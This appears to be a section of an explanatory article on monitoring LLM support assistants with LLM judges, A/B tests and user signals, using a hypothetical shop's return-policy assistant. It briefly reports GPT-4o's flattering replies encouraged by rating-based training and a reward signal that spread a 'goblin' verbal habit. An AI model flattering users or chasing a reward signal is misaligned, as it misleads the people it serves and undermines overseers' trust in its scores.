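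The system's overall check passed all 220 conversations. It didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a batch of 100 conversations that had passed, human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The correction formula for judge errors can't recover the true rate from a check that passes every answer, because *q1* is then 1 and *q0* is 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

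The paper's title comes from an estimate that the automatic check captured about a fifth of the recurring faults that people found. In one batch it captured two out of nine, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 55%. This capture rate is a poor measure of how well the judge model could detect faults, because most of its warnings were not acted on. But the judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, so it may also have raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues sorted its notes by keyword, which doesn't establish how many were right.

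The shop could make the same mistake if its judge wrote "promises 60 days, but the policy gives 30" in the explanation and then passed the reply for being friendly and short. Staff should sometimes read the explanations of replies that passed. If the same complaint keeps appearing, they should add a criterion for it to the rubric and use that criterion in the alerts.

### Has live scoring caught a fault first?

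Public examples are scarce. The clearest comes from Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, and is about its own product. One of its agents suggests checks for customers to run on their data. For one task, the agent was meant to suggest rules that compare two fields, such as a rule that one date must always come after another. Segner reports in *LLM-As-Judge* that it instead suggested an alert for an empty ID field, which was a valid check but not the kind specified in its instructions. An LLM judge that monitored instruction adherence flagged the suggestion and correctly explained the mistake.

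Segner argues that users probably wouldn't have reported such a fault, which is plausible because the suggestion worked. But the post doesn't say how many answers were affected, how long the problem lasted or how many false alarms the judge raised. The agent's output was structured, so a few lines of code could probably have counted the fields in each rule.

Measurements of live traffic have been more clearly useful after someone has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that its tone was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, but the rise didn't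 seem especially alarming.

The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time word counts showed where it was concentrated. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without it. OpenAI then found that, in 76.2% of the training datasets it checked, a reward signal for this personality had favoured answers with creature words. As with GPT-4o, a score used in training had encouraged the fault. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. A word count could have been run on every answer from the start, but nobody had a reason to track the word "goblin" until people noticed the habit.

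Automated checks have also caught faults before release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that simulated customers' use of an application over four weeks and flagged two of 38 test runs for rollback. None of the versions it approved later triggered a rollback, but that result relied on the system's own criteria, so it couldn't reveal faults those criteria didn't cover.

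Companies seldom publish reports on routine catches like these, because a fault stopped before users notice brings no complaints and gives them little reason to write about it. Faults that nobody noticed also go unreported, so published cases can't show what share of faults live scoring catches. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* says that around 64% of the company's A/B tests produce something useful, which can mean catching a regression, ruling out an idea or refining a hypothesis, but it gives no separate figure for regressions.

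The shop can estimate this for its own monitor by adding errors on purpose. It could copy a day's 1,000 sampled replies, change 50 good ones in the copy to promise a 60-day return period, and score both sets. If the judge passes 95% of good replies and fails 70% of the changed ones, the pass rate should be about three points lower for the copy. Whether that drop triggers an alert depends on the shop's threshold.

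## Do the scores track harm to users?

A monitored score for the shop's support assistant can fall or hold steady, whether or not harm to users rises.

| | Harm doesn't rise | Harm rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Score falls** | The judge gets a stricter definition of "friendly" | A new model often promises a 60-day return period |
| **Score holds** | The assistant answers a normal day's questions as well as before | The assistant gives one customer a wrong deadline for an expensive return |

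The stricter definition might lower the pass rate from 90% to 85% even though customers get the same replies as before. The judge marks hundreds of the new model's replies about returns as failures, and the resulting drop in the pass rate is a useful warning.

The wrong deadline is the hardest case to detect. Suppose a customer bought a $600 coffee machine 25 days ago and asks how long she has to return it. The assistant confidently tells her she has another five weeks. She waits three weeks, the shop refuses the return, and she has to keep a machine she doesn't want. The monitor would probably never sample that reply, and if it did, one failure among 1,000 answers would lower the day's pass rate by only a tenth of a point.

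### Why an average can miss the harm

A pass rate counts every answer equally, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on how much is at stake, whether the customer relies on it, and what happens next. For money, a rough formula is

expected loss = number of wrong answers × chance that a customer acts on one × loss if she does

Suppose the assistant makes only two kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Wrong answers a day | Customers who act on them | Loss each | Total loss a day |
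|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 300 | 10% | $5 | $150 |
| Wrong return deadline | 20 | 50% | $80 | $800 |

The shop then updates the assistant. Mistakes about opening hours fall to 150 a day, but mistakes about deadlines rise to 40. The share of correct answers rises from 98.4% to 99.05%, but customers' losses also rise, from $950 a day to $1,675.

Who bears the cost of a mistake can also depend on what the shop does next. If it honours the assistant's promise of a 60-day return, the shop bears the cost and the customer loses nothing. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a customer who is told on day 28 that she is too late may keep a kettle she could have returned and never contact the shop again.

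### Do judges know what users think?

Few studies compare judges' scores with harm, but several compare them with users' opinions. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers she picks, proposes ways to tailor a research report to her, and then writes it. The tool did well in automatic tests with simulated users. In 90-minute interviews, 21 real researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced.

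In the users' 1,044 verdicts, the team found nine common complaints that the automatic tests had missed. Some profiles took a detail from one paper and applied it to all of a person's work, and some proposals were so narrow that the report would have left out useful material. The team then asked four judge models to predict whether a user had liked each output, giving them the same context as the user, a definition of the possible fault and six examples. No judge did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right about two-thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for every disliked one.

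Judges may do better for the shop, because personal taste matters less in an answer about a returns policy than in a tailored research report. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform and estimate each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations themselves. The estimates correlated at 0.47 with those ratings, compared with 0.36 for a simple label of the customer's tone. This is a vendor's study of its own method, but it includes some unfavorable results.

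The model was good at sorting conversations into groups. When it estimated a 5, about 3% of customers had given a low rating (1 to 3), and when it estimated a 1, about 86% had. It was much worse at finding individual unhappy customers. It caught 31% of the 355 low ratings, and about half of its warnings were false. It had particular trouble with polite customers. One wrote that the platform had taken a donation twice and wouldn't refund it. The model estimated a 4, but the customer gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

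### Judge scores and A/B results

A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to random groups of users, measure what people do rather than what they say. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared automatic scores with A/B results for an assistant at Meta. Their scoring model estimated how likely a user was to return within six hours. They then tried to predict which changes would significantly raise or lower engagement over seven days.

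On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the raw score had an F1 of 34.3%, and 31 of its 72 predictions had the wrong direction. The researchers had fitted a correction to earlier A/B results and finalized it before these experiments ran. With the correction, F1 rose to 81.1% and no prediction had the wrong direction. On another set of 157 comparisons, the corrected score had an F1 of 72.4%. The best of five other evaluators in use at Meta, which included judges and rule-based checks, had an F1 of 46.7%.

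Much of the improvement came from telling the software whether the new model belonged to a more or less capable tier than the old one. When both were in the same tier, the correction raised F1 only from 63.0% to 66.7%, a gain that could be due to chance. The shop's usual changes, such as a new prompt, are more like these same-tier comparisons.

The Brazilian bank Nubank had good results with a judge criterion close to the outcome it cared about. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that assessed whether the bank's card-support agent had handed a customer to a human unnecessarily. Nubank used it on simulated conversations to improve the agent. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with its predecessor. Its net promoter score, which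 is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, was 36.69 points higher. But the new agent also handled a wider range of requests, so the gains can't all be attributed to the judge. And because only versions that did well in simulation were tested live, nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done.

Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, report a similar success at Netflix. In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, short explanations that a judge had approved led people to watch more titles that were new to them. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that the explanations worked but not how much the judge contributed.

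A total score can also track outcomes less closely than some of its individual criteria do. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 60 sales conversations between human consultants and customers of a Chinese matchmaking platform, 25 of which had ended in a purchase. The total over seven criteria had a correlation of 0.27 with buying. Two criteria had higher correlations on their own: finding out what the customer needed (0.37) and pacing, or judging when to press ahead or pause (0.35). Remembering earlier parts of the conversation was almost unrelated to buying (0.02). Giving more weight to pacing and none to memory raised the total's correlation to 0.35. With only 60 conversations, these differences are uncertain.

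Results outside chatbots are less encouraging. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had a model judge pick the winners of 330 A/B tests of web pages from screenshots. Its kappa with the real results was 0.14, barely above chance. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other far more, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Fifteen human experts also agreed fairly well with each other (0.53) but picked winners no better than chance. Agreement between judges, or between judges and experts, is therefore weak evidence that a score predicts what users will do.

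None of these studies measured harm. Their outcomes were satisfaction, engagement, self-service, viewing, sales and page conversions, and any of these can improve while users become worse off.

### People can like answers that harm them

The kettle customer would probably give the false 60-day reply a thumbs-up, because it is friendly and tells her what she hoped to hear. The correct reply would disappoint her and might get a worse rating. Satisfaction measured at the end of a conversation can only reflect what the customer knows by then. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the model's flattering replies.

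Even well-informed customers can be happy with a service that has caused them trouble. In Potteiger's data, 62% of conversations came from customers who reported a specific problem and still seemed satisfied. Those who left a rating gave an average of 4.65 out of 5, slightly higher than the average from satisfied customers who reported no problem.

Engagement can be even more misleading. If the kettle customer comes back two hours later to ask why the returns page says 30 days, Meta's six-hour measure would count her return as a success. Sales have the same weakness. The matchmaking customers were parents paying up to 1,688 yuan a year to find partners for their adult children, and a purchase doesn't show that the service helped them. The consultants who paced the conversation well sold more, so the company's and customers' interests may have aligned in that case, but in other businesses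 pressuring customers might sell more.

There is no standard measure of welfare to use instead. Rao and colleagues list the lack of metrics for benefits to people as an open problem in monitoring. The shop has an easier task than most companies because many of its customers' losses are in money or time. For a companion chatbot or a health assistant, the loss is hard even to define.

### Signals from users

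The shop can collect several signals besides the judge's score, but each has gaps.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Replies that please or annoy people immediately | Few people vote, and a misled customer may vote up |
| Rephrased question | A reply that missed the point | Careful customers also ask twice |
| Abandoned conversation | A customer who gave up | Satisfied customers leave too |
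| Request for a person | A problem the assistant couldn't solve | A handover is often right for a hard case |
| Refused return or late refund | A loss with a known amount | It may come weeks later, and some customers never try |
| Incident report | Severe or unusual harm | Somebody has to notice the harm and report it |
| Follow-up survey | What happened after the conversation | Many people don't reply |

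Usually, only a small minority of users choose to give ratings. Customers rated only 5.55% of Potteiger's conversations, and 91% of those ratings were a 4 or 5. The people who rate may differ from those who don't, and collecting more ratings won't correct this.

Ratings also depend on when users are asked. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, with language models playing the users. When an agent had failed at its task, the simulated users gave it an average of 3.55 out of 5 at the end of the conversation. After they checked the website and saw that nothing had changed, the average fell to 2.39. Part of this drop is misleading, because some users had asked only for a draft and later marked the agent down for not submitting the form. But the shop has the same basic problem, because its customers can't judge a promise about refunds until they try to get one.

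The shop also shouldn't rely on simulated customers for satisfaction ratings. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing users rated the practical usefulness of the answers they received at 1.997 out of 2, while real people gave 1.573.

Refused returns are probably the shop's best single signal. The shop can use its records to count the customers who asked the assistant about a return and later had it refused. Staff can read those conversations to see whether the assistant misled the customer. This misses people who gave up because the assistant wrongly told them they were too late. To find them, the shop could use a simple rule to flag conversations in which the assistant refused a return on an order less than 30 days old.

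Incident reports are more useful for identifying severe harm than for measuring trends. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that incident reports depend heavily on news coverage. Public incident databases also use different criteria for what to include. Within the shop, the number of reports might change simply because staff had a new form.

Two or three weeks after a conversation, the shop could survey a random sample of customers and ask directly about the outcome: "Did things turn out the way the assistant told you?" It should compare customers who reply with those who don't, using facts it already has, such as order value and whether they received a refund.

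### Testing a score as a stand-in for harm

These signals arrive too slowly for daily monitoring, so the shop will still want a score that predicts them. It can improve that score by weighting each failure according to its likely cost. In the two-mistake example, a wrong opening time costs customers 50 cents on average (10% of $5) and a wrong deadline costs $40 (50% of $80), so one deadline mistake should count as much as 80 mistakes about opening hours. With these weights, the score would have worsened after the update, as it should. The shop can also weight the judge's errors. When Kong and colleagues tuned Netflix's judges, they gave catching bad text three times the weight of passing good text, because a good explanation that the judge rejects can be rewritten or dropped, while a bad one that it passes reaches members.

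Like risk-weighted sampling, severity weights make the score noisier. With 20 deadline mistakes a day, a 5% sample contains one on average, which represents $800 of losses. The estimate would miss most of the harm on a day when the sample contained none, and nearly double on a day when it contained two. The shop would need to check every answer about deadlines or average over several weeks. The weights are also partly guesswork, so the shop should try a few reasonable sets and be cautious if they lead to different conclusions.

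Next, the shop can follow up random samples of passed and failed conversations, using its records and asking customers to find out how many in each group ended in a loss. Suppose 12% of the failed conversations did, and 3% of those that passed. The score is informative, since a failed conversation is four times as likely to end in a loss. But if 90% of conversations pass, then every 1,000 conversations would include 27 losses among those that passed and 12 among those that failed. Staff who read only the failures would miss more than two-thirds of the losses.

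Even this doesn't show that raising the score will reduce harm. A friendlier prompt could raise the pass rate by three points without preventing any refused returns. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that a score can perfectly explain individual users' outcomes even when changes in the score don't predict whether a new version will help or hurt. It's also possible for changes in a score to predict a new version's effect when the score doesn't explain individual outcomes. Before releasing a change because of its score, a company needs to know whether past changes in the score predicted changes in the outcome.

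This requires a record of past updates that had both a score and an A/B test. For each one, the company compares the change in the score with the change in the outcome. Both measurements are noisy, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of the score changes × reliability of the outcome changes

Measurement noise can make a score look less predictive of outcomes than it is. Schultzberg gives an invented example of a support agent, where the outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for seven days without help from a person. The true R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains, is 0.6. The reliabilities, the share of the variation in each measurement that is real rather than noise, are 0.8 and 0.5, so the observed R² is only 0.24. A company can correct for this if it knows how large the measurement errors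 are.

In the same example, suppose the company accepts at most a 10% chance of releasing a change that doesn't help or of dropping one that does. It could then skip the A/B test and release a change if the score rose by at least 2.94 points, or drop it if the score fell by at least 3.02. Only 14% of changes would score high enough to release this way, and 6% low enough to drop. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though the score is a fairly good predictor.

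The record has to contain similar kinds of change. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes where the score predicts nothing within either group, but the R² is 0.81 when he combines them. The judge also has to be equally accurate on the old and new versions, as with the correction formula. In another of his examples, a three-point drop in the judge's sensitivity on the new version makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

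The paper's only real data come from 183 headline tests at the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023, and the method sent every change to an A/B test. The mismatch between the score and the outcome may explain this, because a headline that tells the whole story gives readers less reason to click.

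For the shop, the outcome should be something like the share of conversations that end in an avoidable loss. Such losses are rare, so the A/B tests have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, the shop would need about 86,000 conversations with each version. At 5,000 conversations a day, the test would take up all its traffic for about five weeks. It could finish sooner by testing only on conversations about returns, where losses are more common.

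### What happens when teams optimise the score

The relationship between a score and an outcome can weaken once a team starts working to raise the score, an effect often called Goodhart's law. One reason is luck. Suppose the shop tries 20 new prompts that are all equally good, with a true pass rate of 90%, and scores 1,000 answers from each. The top prompt will typically score almost 92% by chance. Scoring that prompt again on new answers removes this advantage. Rescoring doesn't help if the prompt exploits a weakness in the judge, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, because the same judge will make the same mistake on the new answers.

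Teams can also raise a score by changing which cases it covers. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a company can usually improve customers' satisfaction with its support agent by passing hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Suppose 80% of the shop's customers have easy questions and the rest have hard ones. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are satisfied, overall satisfaction is 72%. If the assistant hands over every hard case, satisfaction with the assistant rises to 80% even though its answers are no better. The customers may still benefit if the staff handle their problems well, so the shop should measure satisfaction over the whole journey and track self-service alongside it. Gupta and colleagues tracked both in an A/B test of Nubank's card-delivery agent. Satisfaction improved by 37 points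 and self-service by 29, which would be hard to achieve through handovers alone.

The score becomes much less informative if the same judge also filters which answers customers see. At Netflix, a model rewrites each rejected text using the judge's reasons for rejecting it, up to three times. In a test with four models, the share of texts that passed rose with every extra attempt, though the weakest model's share was still below 50% after 12 attempts.

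Suppose the shop did this with the judge described earlier, which passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If 10% of drafts are bad, and redrafts are no better, the share of bad replies reaching customers would fall from 10% to about 3%. But a monitor that uses the same judge would show a pass rate of nearly 100%, because every reply has already passed. If 20% of a new model's drafts were bad, the share reaching customers would roughly double, to about 7%, and the chart would still show nearly 100%. The pass rate of first drafts would fall from 88.5% to 82%, so the shop should chart that as well. Kong and colleagues likewise treat a lasting drop in the first-draft pass rate as a sign that the model writing the texts has got worse.

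Using a score to decide which updates need an A/B test creates a similar blind spot, because the company stops measuring outcomes for the updates it releases on the score alone. If higher scores no longer led to more solved problems, the remaining A/B tests might not show it. Schultzberg proposes running an A/B test on a random sample of the updates that would otherwise be released without one.
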